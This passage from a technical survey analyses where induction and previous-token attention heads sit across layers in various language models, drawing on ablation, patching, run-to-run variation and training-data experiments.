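All these accuracies are low. OLMo 1B's 1% is 20 correct answers out of 2,000. Removing its induction heads reduced that to 1, while removing random heads raised it to 44. In Pythia 1B, removing one random set of 11 heads raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, while eight other sets gave between 0.65% and 28.3%. Xu couldn't find a consistent cause. Some heads may suppress copying on this test, in which case low accuracy doesn't mean a model has weak induction heads.

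The threshold also affects which heads count as induction heads. Lowering it from 50 to 30 raises the number in Pythia 1B from three to six, and removing all six cuts accuracy further, to 0.05%. In OLMo 1B, removing the two heads above 100 already has the full effect. OLMoE has the same four heads at 30 and at 50.

### Where the pairs sit

The next table gives the most selective previous-token head in each model, along with the induction heads that Xu names.

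| Model | Layers | Most selective previous-token head | Relative depth | Induction heads | Relative depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M GPT-2-style | 12 | L6H9 | 0.55 | L7H4, L8H5, L8H6, L8H8, L8H10 | 0.64 (layer 7), 0.73 (layer 8) |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | L3H2 | 0.27 | L5H0, L8H2 | 0.45, 0.73 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | L5H2 | 0.22 | L7H1, L8H6, L11H14 (of 11) | 0.30, 0.35, 0.48 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | L3H5 | 0.20 | L4H4, L7H0, L7H1 | 0.27, 0.47, 0.47 |
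| OLMo 1B | 16 | L11H10 | 0.73 | L2H11, L4H12, L12H8 | 0.13, 0.27, 0.80 |
| OLMoE | 16 | L8H10 | 0.53 | L5H10, L7H0, L9H8, L12H14 | 0.33, 0.47, 0.60, 0.80 |

Heads in the same row don't necessarily work together. Xu removed each type of head as a group rather than tracing connections between individual heads, as path patching does.

The lists are also incomplete. Xu names only three of Pythia 410M's 11 induction heads, and only the top four of the eight or nine previous-token heads in each of the three larger models. The average layer of the named heads could therefore be several layers away from the average for all the heads.

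### Three Pythia models

In Pythia models with 12, 16 and 24 layers, the most selective previous-token heads are in layers 3, 3 and 5, respectively, at relative depths of 0.27, 0.20 and 0.22.

The placement looks slightly more proportional than fixed. A constant relative depth of 0.22 predicts layers 2.4, 3.3 and 5.1, which round to 2, 3 and 5, and only one of these is wrong, by one layer. Fixed placement at layer 4 is off by one layer in all three models. But if the 410M model's head had formed one layer lower, the sequence would have been 3, 3 and 4, and fixed placement would fit just as well.

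Fitting the previous section's formula for layer number, $\bar{l} = c\,(L-1)^b$, gives $b = 0.72$, which is closer to 1 (proportional placement) than to 0 (fixed placement). But the fit uses only three points, and the 95% confidence interval for $b$ runs from about −3.5 to 5.0, so we can't tell from these heads which hypothesis is right.

Choosing the single most selective head adds more uncertainty. Xu describes each of the three smaller models as having exactly one extreme previous-token head, but Pythia 1B has two. By the corrected formula, L3H5 gives the previous token over 99.999% of its attention, and L6H3 about 99.98%. That difference hardly matters for induction, but if L6H3 had ranked first, the relative depth would have been 0.40 instead of 0.20.

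The 1B model has more parameters than the 410M model but fewer layers, so comparing the two also helps separate the effects of depth and parameter count. The 1B model's top previous-token head is in layer 3, compared with layer 5 in the 410M model, and its named induction heads are in layers 4 to 7, compared with layers 7 to 11. Both differences suggest that the number of layers affects where these heads sit more than the number of parameters does, though the comparison leaves out eight of the 410M model's induction heads.

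The number of induction heads doesn't rise with parameter count either. The 410M model has 11 among its 384 heads (2.9%), and the 1B model has 3 among 128 (2.3%). Xu concludes from all the models that induction heads don't increase in proportion to the total number of heads, but their share is nearly the same in these two Pythia models.

Which heads are identified in Pythia 160M depends on the method. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* traces the "Mary" task in this model and finds L2H6 as the previous-token head and L4H6, L4H11 and L5H0 as induction heads. Of these, only L5H0 is also on Xu's list. Xu's other induction head, L8H2, is a name mover in this circuit, a head that copies the right name to the end of the sentence. Using L2H6 instead of L3H2 would lower the previous-token head's relative depth from 0.27 to 0.18, and the apparent decline in relative depth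 between Pythia 160M and the deeper models would disappear.

Heads in Pythia 160M also changed roles during training. L4H6 began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. At the end of training, it was an induction head in the circuit.

### The wrong partner in OLMo 1B

The most selective previous-token head in OLMo 1B, L11H10, is in a later layer than two of the three induction heads, L2H11 and L4H12, so it can't feed them. It could feed L12H8, but removing just L2H11 and L4H12 reduced accuracy to 0.05%. The induction this test measures must therefore depend on other previous-token heads.

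Weaker previous-token heads in lower layers can supply the information an induction head needs. L0H5, L1H2 and L0H6, all in layers before L2H11, have selectivities of 654, 486 and 239, which correspond to roughly 72%, 66% and 48% of their attention on the previous token. An induction head may not need a nearly perfect previous-token head, especially if several imperfect ones write similar information.

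OLMo 1B's place in a comparison across models depends heavily on which previous-token head we choose as the partner. The most selective head has a relative depth of 0.73, but the heads that can feed L2H11 are at 0 or 0.07. Xu removed all nine previous-token heads together, so we don't know which of the lower ones matters most.

OLMoE has the same problem in a milder form. L8H10 comes after the induction heads in layers 5 and 7 but before those in layers 9 and 12. L0H1 could feed all four, and its selectivity of 2,369 means that about 90% of its attention goes to the previous token.

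Some previous-token heads in the 124-million-parameter model may also serve other purposes. Its five induction heads developed a varied output between steps 800 and 1,000 of training, while its nine leading previous-token heads did so between steps 800 and 4,600. The last of these previous-token heads to do so can't have been necessary for the induction heads to form.

Ranking heads by attention alone can pair an induction head with a previous-token head that it cannot use. A more reliable comparison would start with the induction heads that matter and work back to the heads that feed their keys, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-2 small.

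### The same shape, different layers

The 124-million-parameter model and GPT-2 small both have 12 layers, 144 heads and a width of 768, but previous-token and induction heads are about two layers higher in the first model, which is newer. Its sharpest previous-token head is in layer 6, compared with layer 4 in GPT-2 small, and its induction heads are in layers 7 and 8, compared with layers 5 to 7.

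A shift of two layers is 0.18 in relative depth, while the top previous-token heads in the three Pythia models differ by only 0.07. The heads' depth can apparently vary more between two separately trained models of the same shape than across Pythia models of 12, 16 and 24 layers. The comparison isn't exact, because the GPT-2 small measurements come from different tests.

The two models differed in training data and random starting weights, and either could account for the shift. Xu examined only one training run of each natural-text model, so the results don't show how much the layers vary between runs. In a separate experiment with six runs of a smaller model, each run relied on a different set of heads for the same task.

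Fittschen and colleagues found a previous-token head with a score of 0.99 in layer 1 of another 12-layer model, and Xu's top head in Pythia 160M, which also has 12 layers, is in layer 3. Very precise previous-token heads in 12-layer models therefore range from layer 1 to layer 6, or from 0.09 to 0.55 in relative depth.

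## Larger models and different kinds of induction

The induction heads described so far match the current token to an earlier copy of it. Larger models also have heads that follow the same steps but match on rhyme or meaning, or copy a whole word at once. These heads tend to be in different layers from the heads that match exact tokens. Where a researcher finds induction heads in a large model therefore depends on which kind they count, and on whether they measure where a head attends or how much it changes the output.

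### A head that matches rhymes

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool for browsing attention heads and use it on Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. They find induction heads across all layers. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely, which the researchers call fuzzy induction.

One of the fuzzy heads matches rhymes. In one text, "dream" ended a line, and "gleam" appeared later for the first time. At "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream". This is the usual pattern [A][B] ... [A], with the line break as B, except that the second A rhymes with the first instead of repeating it.

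Luger and colleagues broke the head's attention score down into pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. Features are directions in the residual stream that correspond to recognizable properties of the text. In a literal induction head, the strongest pair would be "the current token is X" and "the token before this one was X". The rhyming head paired an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. This matching was fuzzy, but the head's OV circuit then copied the line break and promoted it as the next token, as a literal induction head would.

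The induction score in HeadVis doesn't count such a match. It is measured on ordinary text, while the usual score is measured on repeated random tokens, but both count only attention to the token after an exact earlier copy. "Gleam" has no earlier copy, so it adds nothing to the average, even if the head gives all its attention to the line break after "dream". A fuzzy head can still get a moderate score, but only from exact matches. At the end of "I'm", for example, the rhyming head attended to the token that had followed an earlier "I'm".

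Other fuzzy heads matched words across languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". A head that helps Haiku answer multiple-choice questions matches even more loosely. Much like an induction head, it copies content from the position it attends to, but it finds that position by matching what the model is about to produce with content the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues think this is one general behavior, though they checked only a handful of examples. Because it is hard to say where fuzzy induction ends, it is also hard to say how many heads do it.

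A survey that relied on the induction score would find Haiku's literal heads but undercount the fuzzy ones in the middle layers. If both kinds count as induction heads, the survey would probably underestimate their average depth. We can't calculate by how much, because Luger and colleagues describe the depths only as early, middle or later, and Anthropic has not published the number of layers in Haiku 3.5.

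The paper's public demonstration covers every head in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, but only some heads in Haiku. Anyone can therefore plot induction score against layer for Gemma without relying on someone else's selection of heads. The paper reports no findings about Gemma, so the demonstration doesn't yet show whether fuzzy heads sit in the middle layers of a second model.

### What a fuzzy match needs from earlier layers

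The rhyming head's key at the line break reflected the sound of "dream", the word before it. An earlier head must have moved information about "dream" to that position, just as a previous-token head moves the identity of A to B. Haiku's tokenizer splits "gleam" into two tokens, so for the query, an earlier head probably also had to move information about the first token to the second before the model could work out the word's sound.

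These extra steps don't necessarily require extra layers. The heads in layer 0 could move the tokens and its MLP could turn them into sounds, so a rhyming head could work in layer 1. More likely, fuzzy heads sit in the middle layers because a model needs several layers to compute sounds and meanings well.

Luger and colleagues describe an early-layer head that acts like a previous-token head in certain places, though they don't report the layers of any previous-token heads. When the tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", this head attends from the second part to the first. It does the same with years, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776, but strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. At a line break, it attends to an earlier line break instead. A head like this would have a low average previous-token score, even though it could supply the information a later head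 needs to recognize a split word.

The information in a key can also come from much farther back than the previous token. Another head in Haiku, in the middle layers, attends between tokens associated with mismatched geographic places. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written information about Zambia to the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This is K-composition, as in induction, but without a previous-token head.

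### Copying a token or a whole word

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy a whole word. They studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, which all have 32 layers with 32 heads each. The study therefore can't show how placement changes with the number of layers, but it does compare the two kinds of induction within these models.

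Feucht and colleagues used words and names that a tokenizer splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They put the word after a run of random tokens, then repeated the random tokens and the word's first token, "w". To continue correctly, the model has to predict "ax". They also made a corrupted version of the text by replacing everything in the first half, including the word, with other random tokens.

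Next, they patched one head at a time. They recorded the head's output at the last random token of the second half in the original text, and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted text. If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head's output probably contained information about more than the next token. Averaged over a set $C$ of 1,024 names, the increase is the head's concept copying score:

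$$\text{Concept}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big)$$

The token copying score replaces the names with random tokens and measures the first of them, $r_1$, instead of the second:

$$\text{Token}(h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big(P(r_1 \mid \text{patched}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big)$$

As a check, Feucht and colleagues also measured the second random token. The largest effects were at most a third of those for names, so the heads with high concept copying scores weren't simply copying any two tokens in a row.

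The top 16 concept copiers were concentrated in the early-middle layers. The top 16 token copiers were more scattered and more likely to be in late layers. Few heads were near the top of both lists, and the two scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

| Model | Kind of head | Examples among the top heads | Relative depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Token copier | L11H2 | 0.35 |
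| Llama-2-7B | Concept copier | L13H23, L14H1 | 0.42, 0.45 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Token copier | L9H2, L18H10, L21H8 | 0.29, 0.58, 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Concept copier | L10H12, L10H21, L15H18, L17H31 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.48, 0.55 |

The examples overlap in depth, so the difference between the two kinds is a tendency and not a strict division.

Part of this difference comes from the test itself. Feucht and colleagues insert a head's output at the last random token, but measure the probability of "ax" one position later, at "w". The information can reach "w" only through attention heads in later layers. A head in the last layer has no later heads to carry its output, so its concept copying score must be zero. Heads in the layers just below have only a few. The token copying score is measured at the position where the output is inserted, so a last-layer head can affect that prediction directly.

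Attention patterns also distinguish the two kinds of head. When a phrase repeats and the next word is "windowpane", split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", token copiers attend to "window" and concept copiers attend to "ane", the end of the word. Ranking heads by their attention to the ends of words would avoid the restriction on late heads. However, this attention had a correlation of only 0.44 with the concept copying score in Llama-2-7B, so the ranking might pick out different layers.

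Concept copiers can't rely on a single previous-token head in the usual way. In the attention test, the last token of a name was two to five positions after the random token that the model had to match. A previous-token head would therefore copy information from another part of the name to that last token. Information about the random token must have come from a head that attends farther back, or from several heads in turn. Some concept copiers might also attend to the name without matching the random token, because the name is the only meaningful phrase in a run of random tokens. Feucht and colleagues don't trace the earlier heads or locate previous-token heads in any of the four models.

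### Removing each kind of head

The clearest evidence for two kinds of induction comes from ablation. Feucht and colleagues gave each model a numbered list of ten words and a second list to complete with translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalized words or exact copies, depending on the task. They also used lists of random tokens for a task that requires literal copying. They replaced the outputs of the top heads with averages and measured how often the model still got the next word right.

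| Model | Without the top token copiers | Without the top concept copiers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Random tokens fail, but translation, synonyms and antonyms don't | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer, but exact copying doesn't |
| Llama-3-8B | Similar, though capitalization seems to use both kinds of head | Similar |
| OLMo-2-7B | Similar | Similar, but copying random tokens also suffers |
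| Pythia-6.9B | Translation, synonyms and antonyms also suffer | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer most |

Llama-2-7B could still copy English words after losing either group of heads, because either kind can do that task. The ten-word lists also test the concept copiers more strictly than the original patching experiment did, since the model has to choose the right word from several meaningful ones.

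Without its top 32 token copiers, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have repeated exactly, changing "in many cases" to "many times", for example. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line.

Pythia-6.9B doesn't separate the two roles as well. Feucht and colleagues suggest this may be because it trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for each of the other models. Some of OLMo-2-7B's concept copiers had high token copying scores earlier in training, which fits the idea that the roles separate as training continues, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia. If longer training does separate them, the layers where a model's induction heads sit could depend on how much text it was trained on as well as on its size.

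Concept copiers also appear to carry meaning in a form that doesn't depend on language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 of these heads while Llama-2-7B was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a Japanese-to-Chinese translation of another word, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads could change the output language without changing the word's meaning.

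### Why attention and output give different layers

Yin and Steinhardt's survey placed induction heads in the early-middle layers. Feucht and colleagues, who studied two of the same models, Llama-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, found more of the token-copying heads in late layers.

The number of selected heads can't explain the difference. Yin and Steinhardt's top 2% is about 20 heads in each model, and Feucht and colleagues plotted 16. If the depths of the heads followed the same bell curve in both cases, 16 heads would span a range only about 5% narrower than 20 heads would.

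The difference between the scores is a better explanation. In Llama-2-7B, the token copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next random token. If both scores followed bell curves, only about a quarter of the top 16 heads on one measure would be among the top 20 on the other. The real scores include a few very high values, so the overlap could be larger, but the two lists could still differ a lot. Feucht and colleagues also adjusted attention for the size of the vector that each position contributes, which gives less weight to attention to unimportant tokens such as the start-of-text token. Yin and Steinhardt's score has no such adjustment.

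Most of the top token copiers do attend to the right token, but the heads with the largest effect on the output tend to be in later layers than the heads with the strongest attention. There are two likely reasons for this, both related to the patching method.

First, the corrupted text lacks the earlier copy of the sequence. In the original text, an early induction head's output might help later heads find the right token and promote it further. Those later heads can't find the token in the corrupted text, so the measurement captures only the early head's own effect. But a late head's output was recorded on the original text, so it may already include the effects of earlier heads.

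Second, the score measures probability instead of logits. Suppose the right token starts with a probability of 1 in 32,000, about what a uniform guess over Llama-2-7B's vocabulary would give. A head that raises the token's logit by 2 would add about 0.0002 to its probability. Raising the logit by 4 would add about 0.0017, more than eight times as much. Measuring probability therefore favors heads with a strong direct effect on the output, and late heads have an advantage because few layers can alter what they write.

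The late heads still matter, because removing the top token copiers prevents Llama-2-7B from copying random tokens. But Feucht and colleagues didn't compare this with removing the heads with the strongest attention scores. If those heads are in earlier layers and removing them impairs copying as much, both sets of layers would belong to the same process.

At least one attention survey is consistent with the results of Feucht and colleagues. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* found heads with high attention scores in various layers of Llama-3-8B, the same model in which Feucht and colleagues found scattered token copiers.

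In Haiku, literal heads were often in early layers and fuzzy heads in the middle. In the four open models, however, concept copiers tended to be in earlier layers than token copiers. The 40-layer model from Olsson and colleagues resembles the open models, with its translation head in layer 7 and its example of literal copying in layer 21. But fuzzy heads and concept copiers are defined differently. Literal heads could also exist at both ends of a model, with attention scores tending to pick out the early ones and patching the late ones.

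### A signal that builds up across layers

*Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (Luick, 2024) measures induction in the residual stream without choosing any heads. It follows the effects of a small change at one token in Gemma-2-2B (26 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and GPT-2 XL (48 layers).

If $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change and $x_i^{(l)}$ the vector at a later position $i$ in layer $l$, a simplified version of the measurement is

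$$R_i^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert x_i^{(l)}(\varepsilon) - x_i^{(l)}(0) \rVert}{\varepsilon}$$

Luick found that the response to small changes kept the same form regardless of their strength, so comparisons between layers need not depend on an arbitrary choice of $\varepsilon$.

In a text of the form [A][B] ... [A], an induction head makes the vector at the second A depend on B. Changing the vector at B should therefore have little special effect on the vector at the second A in the lowest layers, and a larger effect in layers after the induction heads.

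The gradual rise that Luick found over the intermediate layers doesn't show how many heads are responsible. It could come from three induction heads in layers 10, 13 and 16 that each add part of the response, or from a single head in layer 10 whose output later MLPs amplify. The method therefore locates a process rather than individual heads, and it can't identify the layers of previous-token heads either.

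Luick counts attention and the MLP as separate steps, so each layer takes up two positions. Halving a position gives an approximate layer number that can be compared with the surveys. For example, position 42 in GPT-2 XL corresponds to about layer 21.

### Models above 10 billion parameters

The older studies give only rough locations for OPT-66B and InternLM2-20B. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* also examined copying in OPT-66B, but copying was a poor indicator of where induction heads are.

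*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts that removing OPT-66B's heads in order, from the weakest copier to the strongest, reduced the model's total copying capacity almost steadily from the start. If only a few heads could copy, the total would have stayed nearly flat until the end. Since nearly every head copies to some extent, identifying induction heads requires measuring where heads attend as well as how much they copy.

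More detailed data come from Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced HeadVis data for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The scores are averages over many sequences from the Pile, a large collection of text, and not over repeated random tokens. Neuronpedia's entries for individual models, including *Olmo-3-1025-7B*, *Gemma-3-12B-IT*, *Gemma-3-27B-IT*, *Qwen3.6-27B* and *Llama3.3-70B-IT*, each list eight top heads. A number in parentheses shows how many of them share a layer:

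| Model | Layers | Layers of the top eight heads | Average relative depth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 32 | 3, 7 (2), 8, 12, 13, 14, 19 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 5 (2), 11, 17 (3), 29, 47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5, 8, 11, 17, 23 (2), 35, 59 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 64 | 3 (2), 15 (3), 19, 47, 59 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 18, 52, 76 (4), 77 (2) | 0.84 | 0.27 |

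The lists probably rank heads by induction score, the first of four measures on Neuronpedia's menu. The others are previous-token score, attention entropy (how widely a head spreads its attention) and self-attention. If the lists use one of those instead, the table doesn't show where induction heads are.

Gemma's architecture gives some support to the first reading. In most layers of Gemma 3, heads can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. In every sixth layer (5, 11, 17 and so on), they can attend to the whole text, so these layers are better suited to finding distant copies. All eight heads in Gemma 3 12B are in these layers, as are seven of the eight in Gemma 3 27B. For the 12B model, the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in a million. There is no obvious reason for previous-token heads to be concentrated in these layers, because the previous token is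 within reach in every layer, though an entropy ranking might favor heads in these layers.

The first four models have similar average depths, from 0.33 to 0.39, even though they have between 32 and 64 layers. This is consistent with the heads' depth scaling in proportion to the number of layers, but the heads are so scattered that an average over eight of them has a standard error of about 0.1 in the three larger models, so a real difference could go undetected. The models also come from three families.

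Llama 3.3 70B is very different, with six of its eight heads in layers 76 and 77. These six are not independent evidence, because each group of eight heads in this model shares one set of keys and values. The four heads in layer 76 belong to one group, and the two in layer 77 belong to another. Counting each group once lowers the average relative depth from 0.84 to 0.71, which is still late and closer to the token copiers of Feucht and colleagues than to the early-middle heads of the attention surveys.

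Every list in the table has eight heads, so a larger model can't show a wider span just because more of its heads were selected. Heads scattered evenly from the first layer to the last would have a standard deviation of about 0.29. The two Gemma models and Qwen3.6 27B are all near this value, which fits the finding that Haiku has induction heads across all its layers. Olmo 3 7B has a much lower value. This difference may suggest that larger models spread their heads more widely, although within the Gemma family the standard deviation is almost the same with 48 layers as with 62.

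Comparisons within a family also make proportional placement look less certain. In Olmo 3 7B, the lowest five of the eight heads are in layers 3 to 12, with an average of layer 7.4. In Neuronpedia's entry for the larger *Olmo-3-1125-32B*, five of the top eight heads are in layers 3 to 11, with an average of layer 5.8. The larger model has 64 layers, twice as many as the 7B model, so proportional placement would put these five heads around layer 15 on average. Fixed placement fits them much better.

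In the two Gemma models, the lowest five heads are at layer 11.0 on average in the 48-layer model and layer 12.8 in the 62-layer model. The larger model's average would be 14.3 if the heads' positions scaled with the number of layers, and 11.0 if they stayed at the same layers, so the measured value is about halfway between. If Gemma's main induction heads need access to the whole text, their positions can change only in steps of six layers. Qwen3.6 27B has a similar limit, because only every fourth layer has heads that Neuronpedia can score.

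Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-31B* lists eight heads for another Google model, four in layers 3 and 5 and the other four in layers 23, 28, 41 and 59. Their average layer is about 21, but few of the heads are near it, so the full list of layers is more useful for models like this.

Instruction tuning doesn't seem to explain these patterns, because Neuronpedia lists heads in the same five layers for the base model, *Gemma-3-12B*, and the instruction-tuned version.

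None of the published lists gives the layers of previous-token heads in these larger models, but Anthropic's *headvis*, the open-source version of the tool, includes a previous-token score that could be used to find them. Ranking the Olmo and Gemma heads by that score would show whether previous-token heads also stay near the same layer numbers, but it wouldn't show which of them the induction heads use.

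## What moves the heads when size stays the same

Most comparisons between model sizes use one training run per size. If the heads also appear in different layers across runs of the same model, or when the training text or type of attention changes, those differences could explain some of the apparent effect of size.

### Six runs of a 51-million-parameter model

Xu trained an 8-layer model with 16 heads per layer six times, with a different random seed each time. The training data mixed TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a retrieval task. Each retrieval example contained "The secret code is" and a codeword, then some filler, then "What is the secret code?" The model had to produce the codeword.

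Xu looked for heads whose participation ratio, a measure of how varied a head's output is, changed most during training. The table gives the number of these heads in each layer. Layers 1 to 4 had none.

| Run | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | – | – | – |
| 271 | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| 149 | – | – | 4 | 1 |
| 256 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 123 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 314 | – | 3 | – | 2 |

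The heads are at a relative depth of 0 in run 42 and between 0.71 and 1 in the other five runs. Run 42 relies on the bottom of the model, since it was still 94% accurate after all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 were removed late in training.

The results for run 271 are less clear. Removing its four late heads lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. Removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of layer 0 instead, the four that matter in run 42, lowered it to 25.1%. Xu concludes that both runs use the same four layer 0 heads. That would be an unlikely coincidence, because head numbers are arbitrary and a layer of 16 heads contains 1,820 groups of four. It seems more likely that many of run 271's layer 0 heads matter, so removing almost any four does damage. Removing random layer 0 heads would have tested this, but Xu's control heads came from layers 6 and 7.

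The selection method could also have missed heads in layer 0. In run 271, the participation ratios of the selected heads changed by 9 to 11, and Xu reports only that no layer 0 head's ratio changed by more than 11. So the runs probably solve the task in more similar ways than the table shows.

The task isn't a clean case of induction either. The codeword first follows "is", but the model has to produce it after a question, so matching the current token to an earlier copy wouldn't locate the codeword. Also, a layer 0 head can't perform induction.

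A layer 0 head can still solve this task, because the codewords come from a fixed list of 512. It only has to attend to any word on the list and copy it, which doesn't require a previous-token head. The four heads in run 42 gave the codeword 14% to 27% of their attention, at least 42 times the average for other positions. This crude rule might also explain why run 42 scored only 33% on a harder version with longer gaps and distractor tokens, while run 271 scored 66%.

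The six runs show that retrieval heads can form at opposite ends of a model when a task has both shallow and deep solutions. The positions of induction heads are more limited because they can't be in layer 0.

### Repeated runs on ordinary text

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) scored every head for previous-token attention in nine runs each of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The runs of each model used the same data but different seeds.

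Strong previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000 of training, after about 2 billion tokens, in all four models. The layers where the heads formed were less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4 by Trott's numbering, a difference of 0.20 in relative depth.

That is nearly three times the 0.07 range Xu found among the top previous-token heads in single runs of three larger Pythia models. Those three heads may be that close partly by luck. But a one-layer shift matters less in deeper models, because it is only 0.09 in a 12-layer model and 0.04 in a 24-layer one.

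Trott found even less agreement between model sizes than between runs. Previous-token attention was weaker on average in later layers, but there was some evidence that the strongest heads were near the middle. This fits poorly with the idea that previous-token heads are always in the lowest layers.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared runs without looking for particular types of head. They trained models with 2, 4 and 8 layers 50 times each, and the 12-layer GPT-2 small architecture five times. For each head $h$ in one run, they found the head in every other run whose attention pattern was most similar, and averaged the results:

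$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}\;\max_{h'}\;\operatorname{sim}(h, h'_n)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $h'_n$ is a candidate head in the $n$th of the other runs, and $\operatorname{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the two heads' attention patterns, averaged over a set of prompts. A score of 1 means every other run has a head with an identical pattern.

When the candidates could come from any layer, most heads still matched best with a head in the same layer or close to it. Middle layers were the least consistent, which matters for induction heads because surveys often find them near the middle. In one 8-layer model, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 0 to about 0.70 in layer 4, even when candidates came only from the same layer. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

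Still, the scores don't show how far induction heads move. The prompts were short, from 5 to 50 tokens in one test, and may have contained little repetition. Without repetition, an induction head mostly attends to the first token, as many other heads do, so it could match a head that never performs induction.

Bali and colleagues also mapped heads from models of different depths by how their outputs varied. Heads at similar relative depths grouped together, which the researchers take as evidence that a head's role depends more on its relative depth than on the number of layers in the model. This supports proportional placement for heads in general, in models of up to 12 layers, but not for previous-token or induction heads in particular.

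The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, also affected how consistent heads were between runs. In the 8- and 12-layer models, switching from Adam to AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, made heads noticeably more consistent, while prediction error hardly changed.

### Changing the training text

Induction heads that have already formed seem to stay where they are when the training text changes. Xu trained a 124-million-parameter model on FineWeb for 17,600 steps, then on OpenWebText, another collection of web pages, for 8,000 more. The same five induction heads, one in layer 7 and four in layer 8, passed Xu's threshold before and after the switch, and no others did.

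This tests whether established heads move, while the repeated runs test where heads form. If a model's induction heads already work, further training puts little pressure on it to form replacements in another layer. The second stage was also short, at about half a billion tokens, and both collections are English web text. A switch to code or another language might have had more effect.

GPT-2 small has the same shape as Xu's model, but its induction heads are about two layers lower. Training Xu's model on OpenWebText late in the process didn't move its heads down, even though OpenWebText imitates the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 small. This doesn't show whether training on that text from the start would have put them lower.

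In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2026), Sabry and Belz changed the text at the beginning of training by mixing in snippets, each made of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At first, a snippet had a 50% chance of appearing before each piece of natural text, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. Other versions reversed the second copy or mixed both kinds of snippet. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

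| Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Effect of the snippets on induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 12 | 12 | About 3 layers lower |
| 0.5 billion | 30 | 16 | About 2 layers lower |
| 1 billion | 30 | 24 | Higher than with natural text alone, where they first peaked at layers 10 to 11 |

Sabry and Belz call the lower heads "earlier", meaning earlier in the stack of layers, not in training. The shift is 0.27 of relative depth in the 12-layer model but 0.07 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The two larger models both have 30 layers, so the number of layers can't explain why the effect reversed. The 1-billion-parameter model is wider and was trained on about twice as many tokens, and either could be the reason.

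In the smallest model, the strongest induction heads sat higher when training began with more copying practice. They were around layers 2 to 4 when the initial chance of a snippet was 25%, layers 4 to 6 at 50%, and layer 8 at 100%. The 50% mix put them about three layers lower than natural text did, but the 100% mix left them roughly where they would have been without any snippets.

The smallest model was trained on only 2.6 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared after 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models of Olsson and colleagues, so some of the heads in this model may still have been developing. The snippets could have changed how developed the heads were as well as where they would end up.

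These positions come from curves that show the best head's score in each layer, averaged over several runs, which can hide differences between runs. If three runs each had one head with a score of 0.9, but in different layers, the average curve would have three peaks of 0.3. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the highest average score was well below 0.5, while the smaller models came close to 1.0. Sabry and Belz suggest that a wider model may divide copying among more heads, but the strong heads could also have been in different layers in different runs.

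Induction heads also mattered less to the models trained with snippets. Removing the highest-scoring induction head in every layer lowered the smallest model's score on simple in-context tasks by 22.6% after training on natural text alone, but by only 4.9% after training with forward copies. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the drops were 19.5% and 14.5%. The smallest model's results are noisy, since removing random heads *raised* the natural-text version's score by 17%. Still, the results suggest that the snippets moved an attention pattern to lower layers without moving all of the computation that normally accompanies it.

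### Copying and looping layers

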